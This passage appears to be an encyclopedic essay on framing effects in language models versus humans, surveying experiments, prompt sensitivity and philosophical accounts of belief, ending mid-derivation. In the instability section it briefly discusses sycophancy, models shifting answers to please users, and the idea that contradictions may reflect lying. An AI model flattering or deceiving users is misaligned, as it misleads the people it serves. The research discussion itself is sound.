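# Should language models be held to stricter framing invariance than humans?

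## What framing invariance means and why it is asked of language models

A framing effect is a systematic change in answers when the same facts or options are described in a different but equivalent way. Psychologists have documented these effects in people for decades, and in the 2020s researchers began running the same tests on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The best-known test is the Asian disease problem, from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). University students in the United States and Canada had to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs to fight it. One group read the programs' outcomes described as lives saved, and another read them described as deaths.

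| Version | Sure option | Gamble | Share choosing the sure option |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Saved" (152 people) | Saves 200 people | One-in-three chance of saving all 600, otherwise saves nobody | 72% |
| "Die" (155 people) | 400 people die | One-in-three chance that nobody dies, otherwise all 600 die | 22% |

The rows describe the same pair of programs. If 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die, so the two sure options are the same. The two gambles are also the same, because in each one everyone lives with probability one third and everyone dies with probability two thirds. Yet most students who read about lives saved chose the sure option, and most who read about deaths chose the gamble.

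Tversky and Kahneman explain the effect by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which the wording moves. In their model, prospect theory, a gamble that yields outcome *x* with probability *p* and otherwise changes nothing is worth *w*(*p*) × *v*(*x*), where *w* turns the probability into a decision weight and *v* turns the outcome into a subjective value. The curve *v* flattens as gains or losses grow. Saving 600 lives therefore feels less than three times as good as saving 200, which favours the sure rescue. But 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, which favours the gamble.

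Framing invariance, which decision theorists call description invariance, means giving the same answer to equivalent descriptions of the same question. A 1986 report, *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, lists four substantive assumptions behind the standard theory of rational choice and ranks them by how hard they are to give up. Many theorists had already abandoned the weakest, but everybody accepted invariance. For example, a patient who prefers surgery on hearing that 90 of 100 people live through it should still prefer surgery on hearing that 10 of 100 die. People often fail this test, and the report concludes that invariance is essential as a norm but false as a description of how people behave.

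A disposition is a lasting tendency to judge, choose or act in a certain way, such as a belief, a preference or a personality trait. The 1981 students' answers leave it unclear whether they preferred to play safe with other people's lives. Few people conclude from this that the students had no preferences at all, but many researchers draw that conclusion about a language model that gives the same pair of answers.

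Any such test depends on the two descriptions being equivalent, which is open to doubt even in the classic example. The 1986 report counts two descriptions as the same problem if the person choosing would, on reflection, see them that way. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave six models a close variant of the disease problem and noted that its two versions may not read as exact complements. One version mentions only the 200 people who survive and leaves the reader to infer what happens to the other 400, while the second states that 400 will die. A reader who takes "saves 200" to mean "at least 200" has a good reason to answer the two versions differently.

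### Anchoring, order effects and noise

Answers can change for reasons other than rewording. One is anchoring, in which a number seen beforehand pulls a later estimate toward it, even when the number is irrelevant. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number that came up. They then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in groups that saw a 10 and 45 in groups that saw a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not weaken the effect.

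An order effect is a change in answers caused by the order of the questions or of the answer options. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested for this by giving 20 language models pairs of gambles and swapping which gamble came first. If a model picks one gamble 80% of the time when it is listed first and 50% when it is listed second, the order effect is 30 percentage points.

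These labels can overlap. The 1974 paper also describes high school students who had five seconds to estimate a product written on the blackboard. The median estimate was 512 among those who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × ... × 8 and 2,250 among those who saw the same numbers in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The psychologists classed this as anchoring because the students seemed to extrapolate from their first few multiplications, but it is just as clearly a failure of invariance, triggered by the order of the factors.

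Noise is variation between answers to the identical question. The University of New Mexico's teaching page *The temperature parameter* (2026) shows a model answering the same request for an unconventional cat name three times. It produced "Sir Whiskerflame von Purrington" twice and "Sir Whiskerflame" once. Noise scatters answers, whereas a framing effect shifts them in one direction, and telling the two apart requires repeated questioning.

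### How researchers question a model

A language model writes its answer in small units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a score for each possible next token, the software converts the scores into probabilities, and then it draws one token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the leading candidates. If *z* is a token's score and *T* the temperature, the token's probability is

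*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*).

Suppose the only candidates are "A", with a score of 2, and "B", with a score of 1. The model answers "A" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2.

Real Python, a programming site, warns that setting the temperature to zero does not make a model's output fully deterministic, and that Anthropic's models released after Claude Opus 4.6 reject any value other than 1.0. So researchers usually deal with noise by repeating each prompt, which is easy. If a model is evenly split between two options, thirty runs estimate how often it picks each one with a standard error of about nine percentage points, and three thousand runs bring that below one.

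Repetition works well because the runs do not affect each other. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface developers use to reach Anthropic's models is stateless by default, so each request has to include the whole conversation so far. A request that contains only one question gives the model no other context. Developers can also write the model's earlier replies themselves. An experimenter therefore controls everything the model has seen in the conversation, though not what it saw in training.

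Chandramouli and Gernand's study illustrates the usual procedure. They opened a new conversation for every run, set the temperature to 1.0, and randomised whether the safe option appeared as A or B, so that a preference for the letter A would not be mistaken for caution. They ran every combination of scenario, wording and available information 30 times per model and analysed 11,519 choices. Other studies use fewer repeats. Ge and colleagues, for example, asked each question ten times and found that increasing this to fifty changed the results little.

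*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) pooled 1,640 responses to each of two logically equivalent prompts across several families of models. Option B got 4.3% of the responses under one prompt and 68.8% under the other. With this many responses, noise is not a plausible explanation for such a large shift. But repeating a test, such as the disease problem, gives evidence only about the prompts in that test.

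### Comparing a model with people

Psychologists commonly show each person only one version of a framing problem, because someone who has just answered the "saved" version may recognise the "die" version and answer to match. Studies of models don't have this constraint. Nobody in the 1981 experiment answered both versions, so its percentages give only a range for how many people would have switched their choice. If the two groups were alike, that range is 50% to 94%. It would be 50% if everyone who accepted the sure deaths would also have taken the sure rescue, and 94% if none of them would.

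A researcher can put both versions of a question to the same model, in separate conversations, as often as the budget allows. This is an advantage, but it changes what the percentages mean. If 72% of people take the sure option, it may be that 72% would always take it and the rest never would. When a model takes it in 72% of runs, a single system is giving both answers. Ge and colleagues treat their 360 human participants as one population with one rate of choosing each gamble, which lets them use the same formulas for people and models. This is a reasonable way to compare averages, but it doesn't measure how consistent any one person is.

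Three words describe the results of comparing a model with a human baseline, meaning answers from people who got the same materials. A model *reproduces* a human framing effect if its answers shift in the same direction by about the same amount. It *exaggerates* the effect if they shift in the same direction by clearly more. It *lacks* the effect if people's answers shift and the model's do not. Failing to find a difference is not enough to establish a lack, since a small study can easily miss one. Chandramouli and Gernand counted a difference as negligible only when its whole 95% confidence interval lay within ten points of zero, a margin they fixed before running most of the experiment.

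Whether a model seems more sensitive to framing than humans depends heavily on the human baseline. Ge and colleagues found that models tuned mainly for chat were considerably more sensitive to gain and loss wording than their human participants, while models trained for mathematical reasoning were insensitive to it. But their participants were fairly consistent across wordings of these gambles, unlike the students who answered the disease problem in 1981. A model with a 30-point gap between wordings could therefore show a larger effect than humans on the gambles and a much smaller one on the disease problem. Sometimes there is no usable baseline. Chandramouli and Gernand also surveyed 198 students, but the students saw each topic in only one wording, with the gain-worded scenarios always first, so the researchers do not directly compare the size of the students' gap with that of the models.

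### Three questions in "should be held to"

Asking whether models should be held to stricter invariance than people conflates three questions: whether a model is disposed to be invariant at all, whether a given test measures that disposition, and whether the model is reliable enough for a particular job. The answers can differ for the same model.

Disputes about whether models have dispositions tend to start with vocabulary. In Jessica Hullman's *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a satirical blog post drawn from a real talk, a speaker mentions a model's "beliefs" and never gets to the results, because the audience objects to that word and then to every substitute. The speaker's best reply is that human beliefs also depend on the method used to elicit them. The 1974 paper provides evidence for this. One group named values that they thought a quantity had only a 10% chance of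 falling below, or of exceeding, which amounts to odds of nine to one. A second group, asked directly for the odds on those same values, gave a median of three to one. If having a belief required giving a stable answer across methods, people often would not count as having one.

Invariance is not enough for a belief. A pocket calculator returns 40,320 when it multiplies the numbers from 1 to 8 in any order, but nobody thinks it has a belief about the answer. People still dispute whether belief requires some degree of invariance, and how much.

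A test could also fail to detect a disposition that a model has. Psychologists call the property a test is meant to measure its construct, and a question about risk may measure something else. Chandramouli and Gernand let their models read extra information about the options before choosing. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, two older models, most of the framing gap that then remained came from a single scenario, the outbreak described in deaths. It closely resembles the 1981 problem, which textbooks and websites have often repeated. The models may have been responding to a familiar text or to the explicit mention of deaths, and the study did not test which. Either way, their answers to that scenario alone would be weak evidence of their attitude to risk in general.

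We can judge whether a model is reliable enough for a job without deciding what, if anything, it believes. Suppose a legal assistant answers every question correctly in exactly three of four equivalent wordings. Its accuracy is 75%, but it answers no question correctly in all four. *FramingQA* (2026), a benchmark covering law, medicine and finance, found this pattern in open models of up to 70 billion parameters that answered without writing out their reasoning. Their average accuracy could be moderate even when their consistency across framings was near zero. This inconsistency is a serious defect in legal or medical work, and would be just as serious if human professionals shared it.

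There are three main positions on how strict the standard should be. On the stricter view, a model must be less sensitive to rewording than a person is before anyone credits it with a belief, a preference or a trait. On the equal view, sensitivity to wording that does not disqualify a person from having these dispositions should not disqualify a model. On the third view, the standard depends on the model's use, so a system advising on cancer treatment has to meet a tight standard, while one that imitates survey respondents should vary with wording about as much as they do. The first two views disagree mainly about what it takes to have a disposition. The third is mostly about what a model's use requires, and someone could combine it with either of the others.

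## The case for a stricter standard for models

The stricter view starts from what dispositions are for. Calling someone cautious helps to predict what they will do in situations nobody has watched them in yet, such as on a ladder or at the bank. If the caution came and went with the phrasing of a question, the word would predict very little. Applied to language models, the strongest form of the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

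1. A disposition explains behaviour across a range of situations.
2. If a trivial rewording changes an answer, the wording explains the answer and the disposition does not.
3. Language models change their answers when someone trivially rewords the question.
4. So the attempt to credit the model with the disposition fails.

The first premise is close to interpretationism, a philosophical view about what it takes to have a mind. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) summarises it as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. On this view, a machine can have these states whatever it is made of, but disorganised behaviour counts directly against its having them.

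Psychologists reach the second premise through work on measurement. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) draws on a causal account of validity. On this account, a test is valid only if the attribute it measures exists in the test-taker and changes in that attribute cause changes in the score. Lin's opening example is a study in which GPT models seemed to prefer saving more lives and to put humans before animals. When other researchers relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of these preferences reversed, so something other than a view about the value of life was changing the scores.

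That reversal is a response-format effect, a shift caused by the wording, labels or positions of the answer options rather than by the description of the case. Such effects support the stricter view better than the disease problem does, because it is hard to find any difference in meaning between "Case 1" and "(A)".

### The instability objection

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, illustrate the instability of chatbots with the game of twenty questions. The player tells a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, then asks yes-or-no questions. A person would pick an object and stick to it, but the chatbot picks no object and just makes each answer fit the earlier ones. When the player gives up, it names an object that fits all its answers, and if the player regenerates that reply, it sometimes names a different one. Shanahan and colleagues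 think the chatbot likewise never commits to a single character, and that the conversation only narrows the range of characters it might be playing. They conclude that it is "role-play all the way down", and that it makes little sense to speak literally of a chatbot's beliefs.

The example is weaker evidence for premise 3 than it looks. The regenerated reply follows exactly the same text as the first, so the change of object is noise, not an effect of wording. Shanahan and colleagues were also writing mainly about models that had not yet been trained to be assistants. They note that a chatbot could easily overcome the problem by recording its object in a hidden monologue. Many current models write private reasoning before they reply, but this helps in the game only if the software keeps that reasoning between turns.

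In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) present instability as an objection to the idea that models have goals. An agent that wants something will try different ways of getting it. If a slight change in the question makes a model respond very differently, its outputs are hard to see as different ways of pursuing one goal. Goldstein and Levinstein credit the point to Shanahan and others, and call instability "potentially the most serious threat" to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. This is a significant concession because they are otherwise fairly sympathetic to that idea. They argue that models represent the world internally, and they reject the claim that models only parrot or memorise text.

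They suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation may produce a separate agent. The second is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie beneath the changing answers. On the second reply, a model changes its answers to suit the conversation, and its contradictions are evidence of lying rather than of having no beliefs.

The stable-goal reply explains some cases well. A model with the goal of pleasing users will agree with a user who seems to hope for agreement, and Lin describes how training on human ratings can produce this tendency, called sycophancy. But it is hard to see why "(A)" would please a user more than "Case 1". A defender could say that the model wrongly treated the label as a hint about what the user wanted. However, a goal this flexible would fit any pattern of answers, so it couldn't help predict which answers the model will give, and interpretationists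 posit goals only to make such predictions.

Even where the reply works, it shows that the model has a different stable disposition from the one being tested. For example, a model that recommends bonds to nervous users and shares to bold ones may consistently aim to please, but it has not shown a consistent attitude to risk.

### Why ask more of a model than of a person?

Premise 3 is true of people too, as the disease problem shows. Unless people and models differ in some relevant way, the argument also implies that people have no dispositions.

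One proposed difference between people and models is that people give evidence of their beliefs beyond what they say. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as related, so that knowing any two helps to predict the third. An animal's desires are fairly easy to guess, so watching what it does tells us something about what it believes. A model's desires, if it has any, are as uncertain as its beliefs, and a chatbot has no actions apart from its words. If a man says the ice is safe but refuses to step on it, his refusal shows that he doesn't believe it. When a chatbot says the ice is safe in one conversation and unsafe in another, it isn't obvious what evidence would show which it believes. People also have lasting bodies and personal histories, so an odd survey answer can be compared with years of the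 same person's choices.

This difference has shrunk as models have begun to act. In a later version of their paper, Goldstein and Levinstein point to coding agents, which break a task into parts, edit many files, run tests and revise their plans when the tests fail. Smith and colleagues suggest studying agents because an agent's actions can contradict its words. Goldstein and Levinstein still have reservations, because the user sets the agent's goal and each session of the agents they describe starts with no memory of the last. They also cite the philosopher Raphaël Millière, who argues that current training methods produce only shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt.

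Behavioural evidence about models is still more limited than evidence about people, as Goldstein and Levinstein say. But they add that researchers have complete access to a model's internal states, which nobody has for a person. More importantly, a shortage of evidence is a reason to suspend judgement or look for the missing evidence, but not obviously a reason to demand more invariance. A chatbot that gave the same answer to every rewording would still have no life history for us to use as evidence.

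### The argument from imitation

The second proposed difference is that models can produce the signs of a trait without having it. They are trained on human writing, which Shanahan and colleagues say gives them a vast repertoire of characters to draw on. A model can therefore write what an anxious person would write whether or not it is anxious. Lin calls this mechanistic substitution, meaning that next-word prediction produces the answers, while the usual reading of a questionnaire score assumes a psychological process. Human anxiety involves a sense of time, a persisting self and a body that threats can harm, and nobody has established that current models have these. The training data may also include the standard questionnaires.

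An answer is weaker evidence of a trait when a model without the trait can imitate it. Suppose people with a trait give a certain answer 90% of the time, and people without it give that answer 10% of the time. Hearing the answer multiplies the odds that someone has the trait by nine. If a model without the trait could imitate the answer 80% of the time, and a model with the trait still gave it 90% of the time, the answer would multiply the odds by only 1.125.

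Consistency across wordings would help distinguish a real trait from an imitation if imitations were less consistent, but they may not be. Lin cites a study in which GPT-3.5, now an old model, answered a personality questionnaire under thousands of prompt variations, and its answers varied less than those of human samples. Lin suggests that familiar items may trigger stable associations between words, and that a model can lose its consistency when the phrasing becomes unfamiliar. This worry is reasonable, but it is a problem for anyone who also accepts the argument from invariance, because no pattern of answers could count in a model's favour if changing answers show that it has no trait and steady answers show that it has memorised the test.

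We can avoid this problem by using different evidence, such as whether a model's answers about itself predict what it does. Lin's examples are mixed. One model scored low on extraversion in a questionnaire but gave very extraverted replies to open-ended scenarios. In simulations of Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an authority tells the subject to give someone electric shocks, models instructed to be highly agreeable disobeyed much earlier than models with no assigned personality. But when researchers replaced self-description with an indirect test of how models associate words, the scores correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of the text the models generated. The failures may therefore be partly due to the questionnaires.

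Lin proposes a dual-validity framework that combines standards from psychological testing and experimental design. The first concern what a score means, and the second concern whether the thing a researcher varied caused the change in the answers. A study of a model's psychology needs both, because the same output often serves as the measurement and as the result of the experiment. If relabelling the options can reverse a moral preference, a researcher who changes the scenario and the labels together learns little about the effect of either.

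Under the framework, stronger claims need more evidence. Someone who uses a model to classify text may need to show only that it is accurate and reliable, while someone who attributes a trait to it needs evidence that the trait applies to such a system at all. The requirements are strictest for claims that a model's workings shed light on human thought. Most of the framework's strictness therefore depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. The framework doesn't set a number of rewordings across which models, but not people, must stay consistent.

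### Are the swings larger than any person's?

The third proposed difference is the size of the effect. Lin reports that trivial variations in a prompt can make models change their answers more than 70% of the time, a problem Lin calls prompt hypersensitivity. Some models also agree both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts. Unreliable answers limit what a test can show, because a score's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. A test with a reliability of 0.40 can correlate at most 0.63 with even a perfectly measured outcome. For contrast, Lin cites a well-validated human personality inventory with reliabilities of 0.76 to 0.84 over eight weeks, which would allow correlations of up to about 0.9.

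But these figures measure different things. The people answered the same questionnaire twice, whereas the models answered altered versions. Lin points out that a model's answers barely change when it is given an identical prompt at a temperature of zero. A fair comparison would require relabeling the options for people too.

Several claims about people in this debate are not based on measurements of people. Smith and colleagues assert that model beliefs are "far more context dependent than animal or human beliefs", but all their examples are of models. In *The Ethics Engine*, which describes software that gives psychological questionnaires to models, Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos (2025) write that a person doesn't swing from extreme liberal to conservative because of word choice. That is probably true of committed partisans, but the paper doesn't test it. They still think models are worth measuring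 despite such swings in their answers. They would ask a model about authority in ten different ways and treat the mean and spread of its answers as signs of "a psychological center of gravity", much as psychologists combine differently worded items for people.

In an earlier study, *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made a similar assumption: they expected a human to answer the same way whether the options were yes and no or true and false. They put 693 questionnaire items to 17 models and made trivial edits to the prompts, such as adding a space or replacing "Answer" with "Response". With a single space added after a colon, one small model, Falcon-7B, went from always giving a valid answer to never giving one. That is a failure to take the test and isn't evidence about the model's opinions. GPT-4 kept its answer on 88%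 to 95% of items, depending on the edit, and the largest FLAN-T5 model on 96% to 100%. All of these models are now old, and even then premise 3 fitted some far better than others. Without human figures, we can't tell whether GPT-4's 5% to 12% of changed answers is a lot.

The most careful measurement of the swings comes from *The Unsampled Truth* (2026), in which Schwager, Hau and colleagues gave two personality questionnaires to 13 small open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They told each model to answer as each of five personas, such as a 28-year-old who likes street photography and puts off financial reviews. They also used five equivalent versions each of the persona's description, the instructions, the questionnaire item and the symbols for the answer options, most of them taken or adapted from published research. Combining the personas and versions gives 5⁵, or 3,125, prompts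 per item.

The study measured the difference between two prompts by how far probability had to move along the five-point answer scale to turn one set of answers into the other. Moving all of it from "agree" to "neutral" counts as 1, and moving half counts as 0.5. On the Big Five questionnaire, a standard personality test, equivalent prompts for the same persona differed by 0.50 to 1.05 on average, depending on the model. Changing the instructions or the option symbols usually shifted the answers more than paraphrasing the item or the persona.

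They then compared these prompt artefacts, meaning shifts produced by equivalent versions of the prompt, with the effect of changing the persona. If *A* is the sum of the shares of variation that the four irrelevant components explain, and *P* is the share that the persona explains, then

artefact share = *A* / (*A* + *P*).

The artefact share exceeded 50% for many items, including some in the 14-billion-parameter models. This is less damning than it sounds, because four of the formula's five components count as artefacts, so the share would be 80% if all five mattered equally. The result also depends on the personas. A taste for street photography is poor evidence of whether someone is talkative, and Schwager and colleagues accept that weak personas may have made the artefacts look worse.

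This is good evidence that researchers should not rely on a small model's score from one prompt. It is less direct evidence about dispositions, since the models were playing assigned characters with their reasoning switched off. Schwager and colleagues say they cannot draw conclusions about large proprietary models such as ChatGPT. They also note that people's answers shift when the wording or scale changes, and without a human baseline they cannot say how much more the models' answers shift. They suggest averaging over all the prompts and checking what remains against real respondents, but they have not yet tried this.

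Even if someone ran the comparison and found that framing changes models' answers much more than people's, that would be an odd reason to hold models to a stricter standard. If people pass a stability test and models fail it, the same test is enough to separate them.

### Which premise needs full invariance?

The first premise doesn't hold, because a disposition can explain behaviour across situations without explaining all of it. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) define consistency as a matter of degree in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*. They treat a trait as a score *s* on some measure *m* of behaviour, and a model has the trait more consistently the smaller the average of (*m* − *s*)² is.

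A trait requires more than a steady average, however. A model that flipped a fair coin to answer each of 100 yes-or-no questions would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. Its scores would look consistent, but it would have no opinion on any of the questions. The first premise requires answers to particular questions to be more predictable than random ones, which is a much weaker requirement than full invariance.

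The second premise introduces the requirement of full invariance, but it blurs the difference between explaining why an answer changes and explaining the answer itself. A model might take the sure option in 90% of runs under one wording and 70% under another. The wording explains the 20-point gap, but not why the model usually takes the sure option under both wordings, which caution might explain. If a model matched the 1981 students, taking the sure option 72% of the time under one wording and 22% under the other, the wording would determine which option it usually took, and caution would explain much less.

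So the premise can be read strictly or loosely. On the strict reading, any change of answer rules out the disposition. The argument then works, but it also rules out the preferences of everyone who would switch answers on the disease problem. On the loose reading, the disposition is ruled out only if the wording outweighs it. This is far more plausible, but defending premise 3 then requires showing that rewording moves a model's answers more than the disposition does. Schwager and colleagues' design comes closest to testing that, and for some items in small models the wording does have the larger effect.

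Even then, the argument applies to only one disposition at a time. A model may reverse its moral preferences when the labels change and still give the same answer however it is asked for the capital of France.

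## The case for the same standard as for people

People who switch answers between framings of the disease problem still get credit for having beliefs and preferences, so switching alone doesn't show that they lack them. If a model switches in the same way and by the same amount, that alone can't show that the model lacks them either. This parity argument concerns only what framing effects can prove, so even someone who doubts that models believe anything could accept it.

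The argument is a reply to what Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call the robustness strategy. They illustrate it with a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but scores at chance on other instructors'. The tutor starts to suspect cheating or memorised answers, because a real grasp of arithmetic would carry over. Critics of the idea that models have minds reason the same way. If a model had some ability, they argue, it would succeed at every task for which that ability is enough, so when it fails at one, the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

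Grzankowski and colleagues agree that this reasoning can be sound. But a failure is evidence against an ability only if no explanation compatible with having the ability is equally good, and human failures often have such an explanation. For example, people sometimes judge that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. Psychologists conclude that people are taking a shortcut, not that they can't reason about probability. Similarly, many people asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Early and small language models often gave the same answer. In both cases, the question probably resembles a familiar one so closely that the answer comes before any check of the details.

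### Competence and performance

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, accuse researchers of a double standard in how they distinguish competence from performance. They define competence as a system's capacity to meet some standard of success under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely its behaviour meets that standard in an experiment. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or badly despite competence because of nerves. Psychologists allow for both possibilities in people, but Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers who study language models use the distinction almost entirely to explain away successes.

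Millière and Rathkopf regard this asymmetry as a sign of anthropocentric bias unless someone can justify it. Roughly, this bias means judging models by human standards without a good reason and refusing to recognise competence that differs from ours. One form of it is assuming that a model that fails a test must lack what the test was meant to measure. Their counterexample comes from tests of grammar. A researcher can show a model "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" and tell it to reply with the number of the better sentence, or check directly which sentence the model gives the higher probability. The direct check often makes the model look more competent, so some of its failures come from having to answer with a number.

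Relabelled moral dilemmas may involve a similar difficulty, since matching a preference to "(A)" or "Case 1" is a separate skill from having the preference. Comparisons with people can also mislead when the people get more help with the task. In one study, people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

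This defence works better for abilities than for preferences. "Every child have studied" is ungrammatical, but the disease problem has no correct answer, so people and models can only be judged on consistency there. The defence is also easy to abuse, because a defender can attribute any failure to some interfering factor. Millière and Rathkopf treat this as an empirical question and say the most direct check is to look inside the model for the cause. A simpler check is to remove the suspected factor. If a model's moral preferences stop reversing when it can answer in its own words, the labels probably caused the reversals, and if they keep reversing, the labels don't explain it.

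### How badly can a believer fail?

Cappelen and Dever (2025) take a much bolder view in *Going Whole Hog*, where they argue that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and plans. They use the term "performance–existence fallacy" for concluding that something has no mind because it performs poorly. Their main comparison is with eight-year-olds, who contradict themselves, make things up and wander off in the middle of a conversation, but nobody concludes that these children have no beliefs.

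They also point out that many human biases presuppose mental states. Confirmation bias, for instance, is a bias toward what someone already believes, and prospect theory's explanation of the disease problem assumes that people value outcomes.

Cappelen and Dever accept that a system could fail too badly to count as having an ability, just as a runner who never finishes a mile in under ten minutes is not of Olympic calibre. But they doubt that critics have shown that models fail that badly. How many errors a system makes depends on the tasks it is given. An eight-year-old can plan how to eat a candy bar, and even the best adult planner fails at a hard enough task. Critics therefore need to say which tasks matter and why.

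Some bizarre answers also have ordinary explanations. In a well-known puzzle, a farmer has to take a fox, a chicken and a bag of grain across a river in a boat that holds only one at a time. Cappelen and Dever changed the puzzle so that everything fitted in the boat, and an earlier version of ChatGPT still gave the usual series of crossings. When they told it to read carefully and not to assume it knew the puzzle, it put everything in the boat. They compare the model to a student who reads too fast and answers the question he expected.

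They are less convincing about errors on tasks that people find easy. They argue that evolution shaped which conditions are normal for human minds and that training may have set different ones for models, so a task that is easy for us may be an abnormal case for a model. This may be true, but it is no longer an argument from parity, which relies on our already tolerating the same failures in people. If people don't make a certain kind of error, we can't use the comparison with people to show that the error is harmless, and a defender of the model needs some other reason to excuse it.

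### The seminar speaker's reply

Jessica Hullman presents the parity argument in a comic seminar dialogue. The speaker has given models a series of medical decisions and wants to infer their goals from their reported beliefs and choices. When someone objects that a model's numbers may not follow the rules of probability, the speaker replies that people's numbers often don't either. The speaker later suggests looking in models for the properties researchers hope to find in human beliefs, such as some correspondence with behaviour.

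Pointing out that people are inconsistent too is a good answer to complaints that models are inconsistent, but it doesn't address the objections from some in the audience that models are only patterns of activation or have no experiences. In the comments below the post, Hullman says that she is not recommending casually calling whatever a model professes its "beliefs", and that she is sceptical of claims that models have human-like feelings. But she has never seen anyone object to the word "beliefs" when it describes the idealised rational agents of economic theory.

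One commenter agrees that chatbots have no beliefs and adds that, arguably, humans have none either. This is consistent with parity, which requires only that the same evidence count equally in both cases. Few people will want to deny that humans have beliefs, so the argument that chatbots have none needs an account of belief that inconsistent humans can satisfy.

### In-between belief

In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2002) holds that to believe something is just to match a certain cluster of dispositions closely enough. He calls this cluster a dispositional stereotype. In his example, someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to say so when asked, look in the fridge when they want a beer, offer one to a thirsty guest, and be surprised if the fridge turns out to be empty. No single disposition in the cluster is necessary or sufficient for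 the belief.

Some departures from the pattern don't count against the belief. A stingy host who tells his guest he has no beer still believes he has some. We excuse his denial because it happens only in a narrow range of circumstances and doesn't lead us to expect the rest of the pattern to break down. Other departures are harder to excuse and can leave a person in between, so that it is not quite right to say either that they believe something or that they don't. Schwitzgebel's example in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* is someone who sincerely says that all races are intellectually equal but tends to act as if their own were superior.

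We can treat framing effects in the same way. Suppose a doctor avoids risking patients' lives in nearly every decision but gambles when a colleague describes the options in terms of deaths. If this is the only exception, "cautious" is still a useful description of her. If she also gambles when she is tired, when the patient is old and when the form is blue, the description fits her only partly at best. We can judge a model by the same test, asking whether the wording changes its choices in one kind of case or in most.

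Schwitzgebel applies his account to language models in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. He thinks full belief involves conscious experience, so he introduces a substitute, written "belief\*", that requires only the right behaviour and the right inferences. A model has the belief\* that Paris is the capital of France if it:

- consistently says so when asked directly;
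- often relies on it when it matters to another answer;
- rarely denies it or claims not to know;
- commonly draws the obvious conclusions from it;
- keeps doing all this unless it meets new evidence against it.

By this standard, Schwitzgebel found that the models of early 2025 had some beliefs\* and lacked others. Their answers about Paris were very stable. But ChatGPT 4.5 was inconsistent about whether it preferred waffles or eggs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked for the element two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, named iron and then cobalt in the same reply. These models are now old, so the examples are weak evidence about current ones. The conditions still apply, and they are deliberately loose. Schwitzgebel notes that people are also far from consistent and warns against setting the standard too high.

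Because he requires experience for full belief, he would call even a model that met every other condition an in-between believer at best, but others would not. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes wide dispositional accounts of belief, which include dispositions to have conscious experiences, from narrow ones, which leave them out. On a narrow account, a model that fits the dispositional pattern is a full believer.

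Some philosophers reject both versions. They hold "deep" accounts, on which having a belief means having some inner feature that causes the pattern of behaviour (Moore, 2023, *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*). A framing effect is then only indirect evidence about belief, because the feature could be present even when the wording distorts its effect on behaviour. This applies equally to models and people, so the case for the same standard doesn't depend on which account of belief is correct.

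### When equivalent descriptions carry different information

Some framing effects may not be faults, although the discussion so far has treated them as faults that we forgive in people. In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie point out that a listener learns both from what a description says and from the speaker's choice to put it that way. That choice can be informative even when the alternatives are logically equivalent, meaning that each is true whenever the other is.

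Take a glass of water that someone could describe as half full or half empty. *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* presents evidence that speakers tend to describe things in terms of whatever has increased. A speaker who saw the glass when it was full is therefore more likely to call it half empty. Suppose speakers say "half empty" 70% of the time if the glass started full and 30% of the time if it started empty, and that the two histories are equally likely. Then, by Bayes' rule,

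P(started full | "half empty") = (0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.7.

When a glass is described as "half full", the probability that it started full is only 0.3. Someone who wants to know whether anyone has already drunk from the glass should respond differently to "half full" than to "half empty".

The result doesn't depend on these numbers. Let *C* be any fact that matters to the listener's choice, and let "A" and "B" be the only two descriptions on offer. Hearing "A" multiplies the odds of *C* by

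P("A" | *C*) / P("A" | not *C*).

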